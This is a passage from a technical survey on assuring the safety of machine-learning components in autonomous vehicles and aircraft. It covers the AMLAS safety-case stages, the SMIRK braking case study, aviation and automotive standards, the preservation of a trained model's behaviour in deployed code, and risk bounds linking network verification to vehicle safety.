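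Engineers also write *operational scenarios*, which are sequences of events such as changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light, and justify their selection. They run the system through these scenarios and record the *integration test results*. The tests can use a simulator, a simulator connected to the real hardware, a test track, or a "shadow" installation that runs in real traffic while another system controls the vehicle. If they use a simulator, they need a further claim that it represents the real system well enough (G6.5).

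Four more claims concern operation after the tests:

- **G6.6:** The system is designed so that the predicted errors do not violate a safety requirement.
- **G6.7:** The behaviour observed in operation continues to satisfy the requirements.
- **G6.8:** Monitoring will identify any logged error that could violate a requirement.
- **G6.9:** The system responds acceptably when monitoring finds an error.

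G6.8 and G6.9 support G6.6. Suppose the log records that a pedestrian detector is reliable only in daylight. The car can measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it falls too low. The light sensor supports G6.8, and the handover supports G6.9. But the handover needs its own evidence, because the driver may not be ready to take over, as the operator in the Tempe crash was not.

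Missed objects are harder to monitor than false detections because they leave no box for the software to check. It can test a false detection against rules, for instance that pedestrians should be on the ground. To catch a missed pedestrian, the system needs another source of information, such as radar or earlier frames.

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector that is right in 80% of frames, in a system that uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. But neighbouring frames often fail together, so the evidence for G6.6 has to come from sequences of frames.

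### What changed in 2025

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps the first five stages largely unchanged but rewrites the sixth. It reuses the labels, so G6.2 and G6.5 now stand for different claims.

| Topic | 2021 guidance | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | erroneous behaviour log, operational scenarios | log of deployment assumptions, specification of the target platform |
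| Changed hardware or software | engineers check that the hardware is suitable | a separate claim that no change breaks a safety requirement (G6.2) |
| Integration tests | a claim that the simulator is representative (G6.5) | a test plan, and a claim that the tests check the assumptions (G6.5) |
| Errors in operation | separate claims about tolerance, monitoring and response (G6.6, G6.8, G6.9) | one claim that violated assumptions are managed acceptably (G6.4) |

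The new G6.2 helps anyone who wants to use a proof about a network, because it includes quantization and changed software libraries in the safety argument. In the paper's example, engineers develop a road-sign detector with TensorFlow, but the car needs TensorFlow Lite, which quantizes the weights. They repeat their verification activities on the car's hardware. This works for tests, but most formal verifiers analyse a model of the network, whatever hardware they run on. To keep a certificate, the engineers would need the margin rule or a new proof about the integer network.

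The new template is weaker on predicted errors because it no longer has a separate claim that the design tolerates them. The accompanying text still calls for monitoring and for recovery mechanisms, such as switching to another component, but an engineer who fills in only the template's boxes could leave these out.

Paterson and colleagues also want engineers to keep checking whether the requirements themselves are still suitable. When one team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, new hazards emerged during deployment. In one, the software classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The team had to reconsider the hazard analysis, which takes place before stage 1.

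### SMIRK, a worked safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK operates on rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

When the radar software calculates that the car will hit something within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, the *anomaly detector*, compresses and reconstructs the image. A poor reconstruction indicates that the image doesn't resemble the training data. If the image passes this check and the object satisfies some simple rules, SMIRK brakes.

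The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The researchers turned the "if" into a requirement to identify every pedestrian when the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision. They turned the "only if" into a requirement to reject objects that don't resemble the training data, because unnecessary braking can also kill. They then set numerical limits, and a separate team tested the network on 208,884 simulated images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker and some simple shapes, none of which had appeared in training.

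| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

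The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The independent team concluded that the network met all the requirements. But the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences, and the complete component had them in 2.3%. It passed because the test used a limit of 3%. The 93% limit also has a weak basis, because Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked by experiment that it worked for SMIRK, rather than deriving it from an acceptable level of risk.

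The anomaly detector brought the false detections below their limit, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 metres of the car. According to the published counts for each figure, 2,546 of these misses were of the construction worker, who apparently looked too different from the three figures in the training data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly from then on, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of an encounter.

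The erroneous behaviour log has entries for partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's poor performance at close range, where the researchers switched it off. It has no entry for the construction worker, so an argument that the design tolerates every logged error would not cover him.

#### Integration tests

The researchers chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 combinations of position, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of values appeared at least once. In all 25, SMIRK braked as soon as the radar software reported an imminent collision. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with simple shapes.

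In two of the 25, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed 18 metres to stop, and the pedestrian would have covered another 7 in that time, so no detector could have prevented the collision. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. At 7 m/s² it would have stopped in less than 9 metres, so the brakes were probably weaker than that or came on late. The tests recorded no delay, but they measured it from the radar's report, so they would not show whether the report itself was late.

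Both collisions counted as successful tests because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake. The safety case therefore supports the claim that the vehicle brakes, which is weaker than the claim that it brakes in time.

#### What remains unproved

Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for the narrow conditions they chose, but they warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. Their simulated scenes contain almost nothing except the objects they added, so the tests provide limited evidence about false detections. All pedestrians have the same radar signature and all shapes share a simpler one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The safety case does not cover attacks or interaction with the car's other assistance systems. It also contains no formal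 proofs, because the researchers considered testing much more mature for networks of this kind.

### From one certificate to "the vehicle brakes in time"

Suppose a verifier produced a certificate that, for every image within 2 grey levels of one test image, SMIRK's detector outputs a box with a sufficient score and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the pedestrian's true box. Engineers would have to add at least nine claims before this certificate could support the claim that the vehicle brakes in time. The labels come from the 2021 guidance.

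| Claim to add | Place in AMLAS | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The certified property captures what "identify a pedestrian" means | J5.2 | NMS replaces the box with a worse one |
| 2. Certificates like this cover the images the camera will record | G5.8 | the pedestrian moves by one pixel |
| 3. The installed program behaves like the analysed network | G5.8 | quantization uses up the margin |
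| 4. The network's requirements are a valid version of the component's | G2.3 | 93% is too low |
| 5. The rest of the software passes a correct detection to the brakes | G6.2 | the anomaly detector rejects the pedestrian |
| 6. Braking starts early enough for the car to stop | G6.2 | the radar reports the pedestrian too late |
| 7. Results from the simulator hold for the real car | G6.5 | the real road is wet |
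| 8. The system handles errors and broken assumptions in operation | G6.3, G6.6 to G6.9 | nobody has logged the error |
| 9. The system requirement is the right one | A1.1, assumed | it requires braking, but not in time |

The sixth claim determines how much the certificate is worth. A car that travels at speed $v$, decelerates at $a$ and first receives a warning at distance $D$ can wait for

$$t=\frac{D-v^2/(2a)}{v}$$

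before it has to brake. At 70 km/h, a four-second warning of a stationary pedestrian comes at 78 metres. With a deceleration of 7 m/s² the car needs 27 metres to stop, which leaves 2.6 seconds, or 26 frames at SMIRK's camera rate of ten frames a second. The detector could miss the pedestrian in most of those frames and the car would still stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 16 metres per second and stands still, only a tenth of a second remains. A certificate for a single frame then matters far more, provided it covers the frame in question.

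Better verification can help directly with the first three claims. The others depend on the rest of the car and on the people who wrote the requirements.

### When the network controls the vehicle

SMIRK's network only recognises pedestrians, but a network trained by *reinforcement learning* may control the vehicle directly. It learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such networks as AMLAS-RL. Stage 3 produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of fixed datasets, because the network generates its own data as it acts. Engineers who train the network in a simulator have to show that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating environment. Stage 6 uses operational scenarios and produces an erroneous behaviour log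 and integration test results, so it resembles the 2021 guidance more than the journal version.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per unit of time. It must reach its goal before the energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Because the network has complete control, Imrie and colleagues apply the vehicle's requirements to it unchanged. This avoids translation errors but keeps any ambiguities in the requirements. Their hazard analysis found a substantial risk after a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but the requirement limits the vehicle to 20 time steps in "an unsafe zone". A vehicle that spends 15 steps in each of two zones would meet the requirement if the limit applies to each zone, but violate it if the limit applies to the total. Another requirement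 rules out collisions with the obstacle but gives a probability of 0.1, which presumably means that the chance of a collision may be at most 10%. The team that verifies the network at stage 5 must settle such questions before deciding whether it passes. If the network fails, the engineers return to an earlier stage, for instance to change the training plan.

### How much confidence does the argument deserve?

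A long argument can look more convincing than it is, because small doubts about each claim add up. If engineers are 95% confident in each of the nine claims above, and the claims are independent, they should be only 63% confident that all nine are true. Without independence, the figure could be as low as 55%. If a claim is false, the car may still be safe, but the certificate no longer helps to show that it is.

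AMLAS does not calculate such figures. Its templates mark where engineers should attach a further argument for trusting the data or the training process. Some other researchers estimate the probability that machine-learning components will fail. Paterson and colleagues object that this work gives no guidance on linking the safety case to how engineers actually develop a network. The objection is fair, but readers still need a way to judge how much confidence an AMLAS safety case deserves.

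Templates also don't guarantee that the evidence matches the claim. The mismatch between 1% and 3% in SMIRK's requirements remained after the independent verification. But anyone can find it, because the researchers published the requirement, the test and the counts. Outsiders could not check a manufacturer's confidential safety case this way.

Evidence from simulators is another weak point. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise badly, including lidar reflections, which caused crashes in the race-car experiments described earlier. Members of the SMIRK team had previously found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results between simulators. To address this weakness, AMLAS requires an argument for the simulator and gives preference to tests on the real system wherever they are practical. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements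 to carry over to real cars, with the data and deployment stages changing most. The requirements could therefore be reused, but the test results would have to be produced again.

Dividing the stages among teams creates a different problem, because teams can use the same word differently. AMLAS requires independent verification so that developers cannot fit the network to the final test data, even by accident. But SMIRK's testers counted a box with an IoU of 0.4 around a pedestrian as a false positive, although braking for that pedestrian would have been correct. The researchers recommend training the whole project team in what such measures mean. When another group applied AMLAS to software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, doctors, developers and safety engineers similarly had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe.

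The gap between teams is widest at the ninth claim, because AMLAS takes the system requirements as given. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS covers only the component and that engineers must combine it with guidance for the whole system. They also list questions it leaves open within that scope: how to define precise measures for a network's safety requirements, how to justify the choice of data from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether old verification evidence is still valid.

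## What do standards ask for between the trained model and the installed software?

AMLAS lets engineers choose how to show that the program in the vehicle behaves like the network they verified. Aviation authorities and standards bodies are more specific about this step, but as of late 2026 their documents on machine learning are still guidance, drafts or proposals.

### Trained model and inference model

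The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. The paper distinguishes the *trained model*, which the training software produces, from the *inference model*, which runs in the aircraft. Engineers turn the trained model into the inference model in three steps.

1. They convert the trained model by fixing its weights, removing the parts that only training needs and, often, translating it into another file format.
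2. They optimise it for the target computer, for instance by choosing a fixed-point number format or Winograd convolutions.
3. They develop the result into software or hardware, under the rules that already apply to other aircraft software and hardware.

When engineers convert or optimise a trained model, they have to identify every change and the tools that make it, and confirm that they expect no effect on the model's behaviour beyond tolerances set in advance. If a change has a larger effect, as pruning or quantization may, they return it to the training phase and verify the changed model there. The "trained model" in a verifier's report may therefore already be an integer network.

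The tolerances determine whether engineers can make many optimisations during implementation. EASA lists Winograd convolutions among the optimisations allowed at that stage if behaviour stays the same. But their rounding errors could be within any reasonable tolerance and still invalidate a proof whose margin is close to zero, as in Jia and Rinard's experiments.

Once the inference model exists, EASA sets these objectives for the applicant, the company that seeks approval:

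| Objective | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| IMP-06 | verifies that no transformation has harmed a defined list of model properties |
| IMP-07 | assesses differences between the training and target computers, such as their mathematical libraries |
| IMP-08 | measures performance on the test data again and explains any change |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | repeats the checks of stability and robustness on the inference model |
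| IMP-11 | tests the model on the target computer, then together with the sensors and other subsystems |

IMP-06 matters most for a proof. EASA expects that applicants will need special methods to meet it, such as formal methods, but also mentions checking that the same test data give the same results. Identical results on test images show that the measured accuracy is preserved, but not that a proof about a norm ball still holds. The applicant also writes the list of properties, so if a certificate is not on the list, the applicant doesn't have to provide further evidence for it.

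If the aircraft manufacturer buys a network as a finished library, EASA waives the objectives about conversion but still applies IMP-06 to IMP-11. The buyer may have no trained model to compare with the library. EASA also says existing guidance doesn't account for features of graphics processors and other AI accelerators, such as pipelines whose timing varies from run to run, so it will have to develop new guidance for them.

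### A description between the two models

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, that adds an *ML Model Description* between the trained model and the installed software. The description records every operation in the network and how the operations fit together, but leaves out training details such as the learning rate. Programmers work from the description and must preserve its *semantics*, the results it prescribes.

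The draft leaves the method to the applicant. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose one based on an error budget. Let $f$ be the true values, $\hat f_1$ the trained model, $\hat f_2$ the installed model, and $M$ a measure of error that must not exceed a limit $R_M$. The engineers look for a budget $g_M$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon_M$ such that

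$$|M(f,\hat f_1)|\le R_M-g_M\ \text{ and }\ \max_i|\hat f_1(x_i)-\hat f_2(x_i)|\le\varepsilon_M\ \Rightarrow\ |M(f,\hat f_2)|\le R_M .$$

Suppose a landing system must estimate its position to within 2 metres on every test image, and the trained model's largest error is 1.7 metres. The installed model's estimates may then differ from the trained model's by up to 0.3 metres. If the trained model's largest error is 2 metres, the installed model has to reproduce the trained model's outputs exactly.

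Averages need their own formulas, and at least one that Valot and colleagues publish gives too small a budget. For the mean squared error, their budget is $\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\,|\mathrm{Bias}|$, where the bias is the trained model's average error. Suppose the trained model has errors of +1 and −1 on two images, so its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula allows for an increase of 0.01. But the installed model could have errors of +1.1 and −1.1, which would raise the mean squared error by 0.21, to 1.21. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error gives a budget of 0.21, which is large enough.

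The method is further limited because it takes the inputs $x_i$ in the formula from the test data. It shows that the installed model still meets its test requirements, and Valot and colleagues report that this worked for several industrial networks, even at lower numerical precision or on an embedded computer. A proof about a norm ball would carry over only if $\varepsilon_M$ held for every input in the ball. QEBVerif's difference analysis and Murray's rounding bounds provide such limits, but for networks much smaller than a camera detector.

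#### How exact must the description be?

Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail, each of which includes the one before. The sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ illustrates them.

| Level | What the description fixes | Result of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | the mathematics, over real numbers | 1 |
| SL1 | the number format and what happens on overflow | 0 or 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, depending on the order |
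| SL2 | the order of all operations and the approximations for functions such as the exponential | 0 from left to right, unless the processor keeps extra digits |
| SL3 | the registers, arithmetic units and rounding rule | one value, identical on both computers |

Some processors have a *fused multiply-add* unit, which computes $xy+z$ and rounds only once. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, $1.23\times1.23-1.51$ gives 0 if the processor rounds the product 1.5129 to 1.51 before subtracting. The fused unit gives 0.0029. A compiler may use either method, so an SL2 description doesn't determine the result.

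A more exact description allows a smaller $\varepsilon_M$, which leaves more of the error budget to the trained model, but it is also tied to one configuration. Valot and colleagues think that reconstructing exactly what a training framework computes takes a great deal of effort, and the work applies to only one version of software that changes regularly.

### What the aviation documents cover, and their status

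The joint document applies to an *ML constituent*. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines this as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers therefore have to assure resizing and normalization too, which is an improvement on a proof that starts at the network's input and omits these steps.

The draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. It also goes no higher than level C on aviation's software scale, which runs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Engineers therefore cannot use it for a network that could cause a crash by itself.

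In August 2025, the two bodies were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked examples should follow in June 2027. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, an early article about the project, calls the document a standard (AS6983), but during drafting it became an "aerospace recommended practice" (ARP).

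EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation, but EASA's summary for a September 2026 conference lists only the first. In June 2026 EASA also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August. Until EASA adopts the specifications, objectives such as IMP-06 remain guidance.

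### Road vehicles and general functional safety

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats pre- and post-processing as parts of the AI system, along with the model, and builds on ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for the safety of electronics and software. ISO 26262 already has a rule similar to IMP-07. Engineers who test software away from the target computer must analyse the differences between the two environments and add tests on the target to cover them. The standard also lists *back-to-back testing*, in which engineers run a model and the code generated from it on the same inputs and compare the results.

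UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists topics the case must address, including sensors, perception and machine learning, but it lets developers choose the evidence. A developer who quantizes a detector would therefore have to argue that the safety case still holds, and could support that argument with repeated tests, a new proof or other evidence.

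ISO and IEC have been writing TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, for machinery, railways and other fields. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, and all were still in draft in 2025. The earlier document on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469 from 2024, is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements.

Of these standards, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the one that deals directly with formal verification. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks. An engineer can follow it correctly and still have a proof only about the abstract network, so evidence about the compiled program has to come from the checks in the other documents.

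| Document | Object verified | Evidence after conversion | Pre- and post-processing | Legal force, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | trained model, then inference model | preserved properties, repeated tests, analysis of the target computer | requirements on data processing, tests with the sensors | guidance |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | ML constituent | implementation preserves the description's semantics | data processing needed to run the model is included | draft |
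| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 | AI system within the vehicle | analysis of differences, tests on the target | included in the AI system | voluntary |
| UL 4600 | whole vehicle | the developer's choice, justified in the safety case | included with the vehicle | voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | neural network | outside its main subject | outside its main subject | voluntary |

A voluntary standard can still become binding through a contract or a regulator's decision.

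### An exchange format with exact meanings

Valot and colleagues use ONNX for the model description because most training software can export it. However, ONNX defines some operations vaguely, as Cordeiro and colleagues showed with convolution, and doesn't specify the order of additions. A file that loads without an error may also be invalid because, according to ONNX's documentation, loading a model doesn't run the checker that compares it with the specification. Users have to run the checker themselves.

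The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX, called a *profile*, for safety-critical systems. Jenn explains in *SONNX*, a talk at the 2026 DATE conference, that the group wants exact meanings without departing from the ONNX standard. A profile can do this by restricting which options an operator may use and fully defining the rest.

An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), turns such definitions into C code. Its developers first describe each operator in words, formulas and examples, then write two formal versions in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. The abstract version contains only the mathematics, such as the rule that each entry of a sum is the sum of the corresponding entries of the inputs. The concrete version is a program that works on arrays as C stores them, in one long row. In a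 table with five columns, for example, the entry in row 2 and column 3 has position $2\times5+3=13$, counting from zero. The developers prove that this program always gives the result the abstract version prescribes, then use Why3 to extract C code from the program.

This would rule out faults like ONNX Runtime's resizing bug for the operators it covers. So far it covers only some operators, including addition and the sigmoid function, and the only complete network in the collection is a logistic regression, a very simple classifier. The developers compile the extracted code with gcc, an ordinary compiler, to check its syntax, so the proof extends only as far as the C code. Using CompCert could extend it to machine code on a conventional processor.

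### Tracing code back to the model

In conventional avionics, reviewers can trace each piece of source code to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE point out that reviewers can't do this for a trained network, because training produces the details of the design and nobody can link those details directly to what the system is meant to do. For example, an engineer who finds a weight of 0.46 in the code can't name the requirement it meets.

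The model description is a partial substitute, because reviewers can trace each loop in the code to one operator in the description and each constant to one stored weight. A code generator helps if it keeps this correspondence, for instance by writing a separate, labelled function for each layer. ACETONE, developed at ONERA, generates plain C from a trained network for this purpose. The code's simple structure also lets engineers calculate the program's longest possible running time, which matters when a result has to arrive before the next control command.

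Such a trace shows reviewers where a layer is implemented, but they still have to establish that the implementation is correct. For a small controller, they could read the code or combine the trace with proved operators like those from the SONNX offshoot. A camera detector usually needs an optimising compiler to run fast enough, and the compiler merges layers and rearranges their arithmetic. If the car's computer builds the program at first launch, as in Autoware, the trace that reviewers checked in the laboratory may not match the program in the car. The manufacturer could avoid this by building the program in advance and installing the same file in every vehicle.

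## Does verifying the network alone make the system safer?

The standards call for engineers to preserve a network's verified properties in the installed software, but they don't establish how much those properties contribute to the vehicle's safety. Researchers disagree about this. Some expect engineers to build safe systems out of verified components. Others would specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle and treat the network as one possible source of failures.

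### Starting with the component

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) favours verifying components, because engineers who build an AI system from separate modules may be able to combine guarantees about the modules into a guarantee about the whole. The seL4 operating-system kernel, which researchers checked mathematically against its specification, is a precedent in ordinary software. The article also suggests proving only that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having to model the real environment. Such a proof would have been little help in Tempe, because the Uber software predicted the pedestrian's path incorrectly.

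Proofs can cover inputs that tests leave out. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that robustness concerns inputs outside the dataset, so a network can't learn it from the data alone. For the same reason, testing on more images from the dataset can't establish it. A verifier can also find faults before anyone builds the rest of the vehicle. For example, Reluplex found an encounter in which an ACAS Xu network's output contradicted the lookup table the network was meant to replace.

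The argument is most convincing for networks with a few physically meaningful inputs. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software wrote its properties themselves, in terms of distances, angles and speeds. For the car in a crosswind, the network's property follows from the width of the road and the limits on wind and sensor error. If the network has that property, its other behavior doesn't affect whether the car stays on the road.

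### Starting with the vehicle

Camera networks rarely have such a property. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue that formally specifying a machine-learning component may be unnecessary, and that engineers should specify the behaviour of the entire system. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a requirement for automatic emergency braking:

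$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{car moving}\Rightarrow \mathrm{dist}(x_{\text{car}},x_{\text{object}})>\Delta\big).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", so the car must stay more than $\Delta$ from every object while it moves. The formula doesn't mention images or networks. If a network's task mimics human perception, they consider that task very hard, if not impossible, to specify formally. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced the toolkit later used on TaxiNet, takes the same position and analyses perception only as part of the closed loop.

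Seshia, Desai and colleagues call the search for small pixel changes that fool a network useful but insufficient, because some misclassifications matter more than others. A car will still brake if its detector labels a lorry as a bus, but it may not brake if the detector labels a pedestrian as a shadow. Local robustness treats both errors alike. It is probably popular partly because specifying it takes only an image, a label and a radius. Even this property is hard to verify for large networks. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues name two obstacles for networks that read camera images in cars: describing the inputs as constraints and handling millions of neurons.

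Some hazards also arise only when components interact with each other or with their surroundings. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties of collision avoidance. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two physically identical humanoid robots, one in a factory and one in a retirement home. A proof about the robots' vision network would not capture how the hazards differ between the two places.

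However, Seshia, Desai and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have to analyse a large system in parts and need some specification for each part. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in where the network's property comes from. Engineers who derive it from the vehicle's requirement, as with the weakest assumption for TaxiNet, know how it relates to safety before they run a verifier, whereas those who define it by a radius around a photograph still have to work out that relationship.

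### A bound on the risk

A simple bound shows how much a proof can contribute. Consider one encounter, such as a car approaching a pedestrian, with many camera frames. If it ends in harm, at least one of the three gaps described at the start has opened:

- $O$ (input gap): some frame lay outside the verified sets.
- $R$ (implementation gap): every frame lay inside, but the deployed program broke the specification.
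- $H$ (requirement gap): every frame lay inside and every output met the specification, but harm followed anyway.

The probabilities of these events therefore give an upper limit:

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(O)+P(R)+P(H).$$

This bound holds whether or not the events are independent. If 5% of encounters contain a frame outside the verified sets, the bound can't fall below 5%, even with perfect software and a perfect requirement. With $P(R)=0.1\%$ and $P(H)=0.4\%$, the bound is 5.5%, and removing every rounding error would lower it only to 5.4%.

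The 5% has to refer to encounters, because an encounter has many frames. If each encounter has 20 independent frames, and each frame has a 5% chance of lying outside, then 64% of encounters contain at least one such frame.

The true risk may be much lower than the bound, because a network can be right about inputs that no proof covers. Tests can measure how often it is right about those inputs. Suppose the proof rules out harm in 95% of encounters, and engineers run 3,000 independent tests drawn from the other 5% without a failure. They can claim with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than 0.1% of the uncovered encounters, which is 0.005% of all encounters. Without the proof, the same claim would take about 60,000 failure-free tests, 20 times as many. This reduction requires that engineers can tell which encounters the proof covers. A proof that covered only 1% of encounters would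 reduce the number of tests by about 1%.

Norm balls cover almost none of the images a camera network receives. If the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples records 20 frames a second on a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car moves 0.69 metres between frames. A white post 20 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to one side then shifts by about 4.5 pixels in the image. In the lane-line example, a ball with a radius of 8 grey levels allowed a shift of only 0.039 pixels, so the next frame is far outside the ball around the current one. By the same calculation, the post would have to be more than 200 metres away for its shift to stay within the ball.

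The first term can also grow after engineers have estimated it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention sensor mountings that wear and vibrate more, and rain heavier than the designers expected. They recommend monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs while the system runs.

### From local robustness to a failure probability

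*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-step method for estimating how much of an input region the network gets wrong and how often the system will encounter inputs from it, rather than checking only whether the region contains any error.

1. They divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same true label. To choose the size, they measure how close inputs with different labels come to each other in the data.
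2. They estimate the *operational profile*, the probability $\mathrm{Op}_i$ that the next input falls in cell $i$.
3. They run the network on random inputs from each cell and estimate the share $\lambda_i$ that it misclassifies.
4. They add up the results, weighted by the profile:

$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

The result $\lambda$ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. Suppose there are only three cells, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 30%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.3% = 0.48%, and most of it comes from the rarest cell. An ordinary verifier would report all three cells as "not robust", because each contains an error.

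Images have too many cells for this. For a simulated underwater vehicle with 256 × 256-pixel colour images, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those, and evaluated a random sample of norm balls in the original pixel space. Training the detector against pixel attacks improved its estimated reliability. On a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can cancel the benefit of greater robustness.

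The method rests on seven stated assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The data reveal how far apart different classes lie | a later image falls closer to another class |
| The data represent conditions in use | engineers collected equal numbers of each class |
| Each cell has one true label | the cells are too large |
| The network beats random guessing in every cell | it is wrong throughout some region |
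| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | light or noise favours part of it |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | one cause affects many cells |
| For images, sampling the balls is the main source of uncertainty | the estimated profile is itself poor |

The fourth assumption matters because most cells contain no labelled data. Dong and colleagues take the network's own majority answer as the true label in those cells, so a cell in which the network is always wrong is scored as having no errors. Their results on three artificial datasets with two inputs suggest this may be a serious problem.

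| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated $\lambda$ | Published 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The method assumes that its data represent conditions in use. If the test data do too, the test error directly estimates the same probability. Yet the test error is higher than the upper bound in all three cases, and almost ten times higher for the sparse data, where the most cells would lack labels. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap in the main example as a sign that the network is robust, but a robust network can still give the same wrong answer throughout a cell. The bounds also look too narrow, because the paper's formula and published variance give an upper bound of about 0.9% for the main example instead of 0.49%.

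Even a correct $\lambda$ would describe only the network. Dong and colleagues write that a machine-learning model "would not cause physical mishaps on its own", so they use a fault tree to connect it to the system. A fault tree shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident, and engineers can use it to divide an acceptable accident rate among the components. In the underwater example, one branch leads from a misclassified object to the vehicle coming too close to a pipeline or cable. The reliability estimate covers only classification and leaves out tracking, late detections and errors in the object's position.

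### Guarding the network while it runs

Engineers can also spend their effort on the software around the network. In *runtime assurance*, the network controls the vehicle only while a separate monitor considers this safe:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor estimates the vehicle's state and predicts whether a simpler backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe after this command.
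3. If so, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise the backup takes over.

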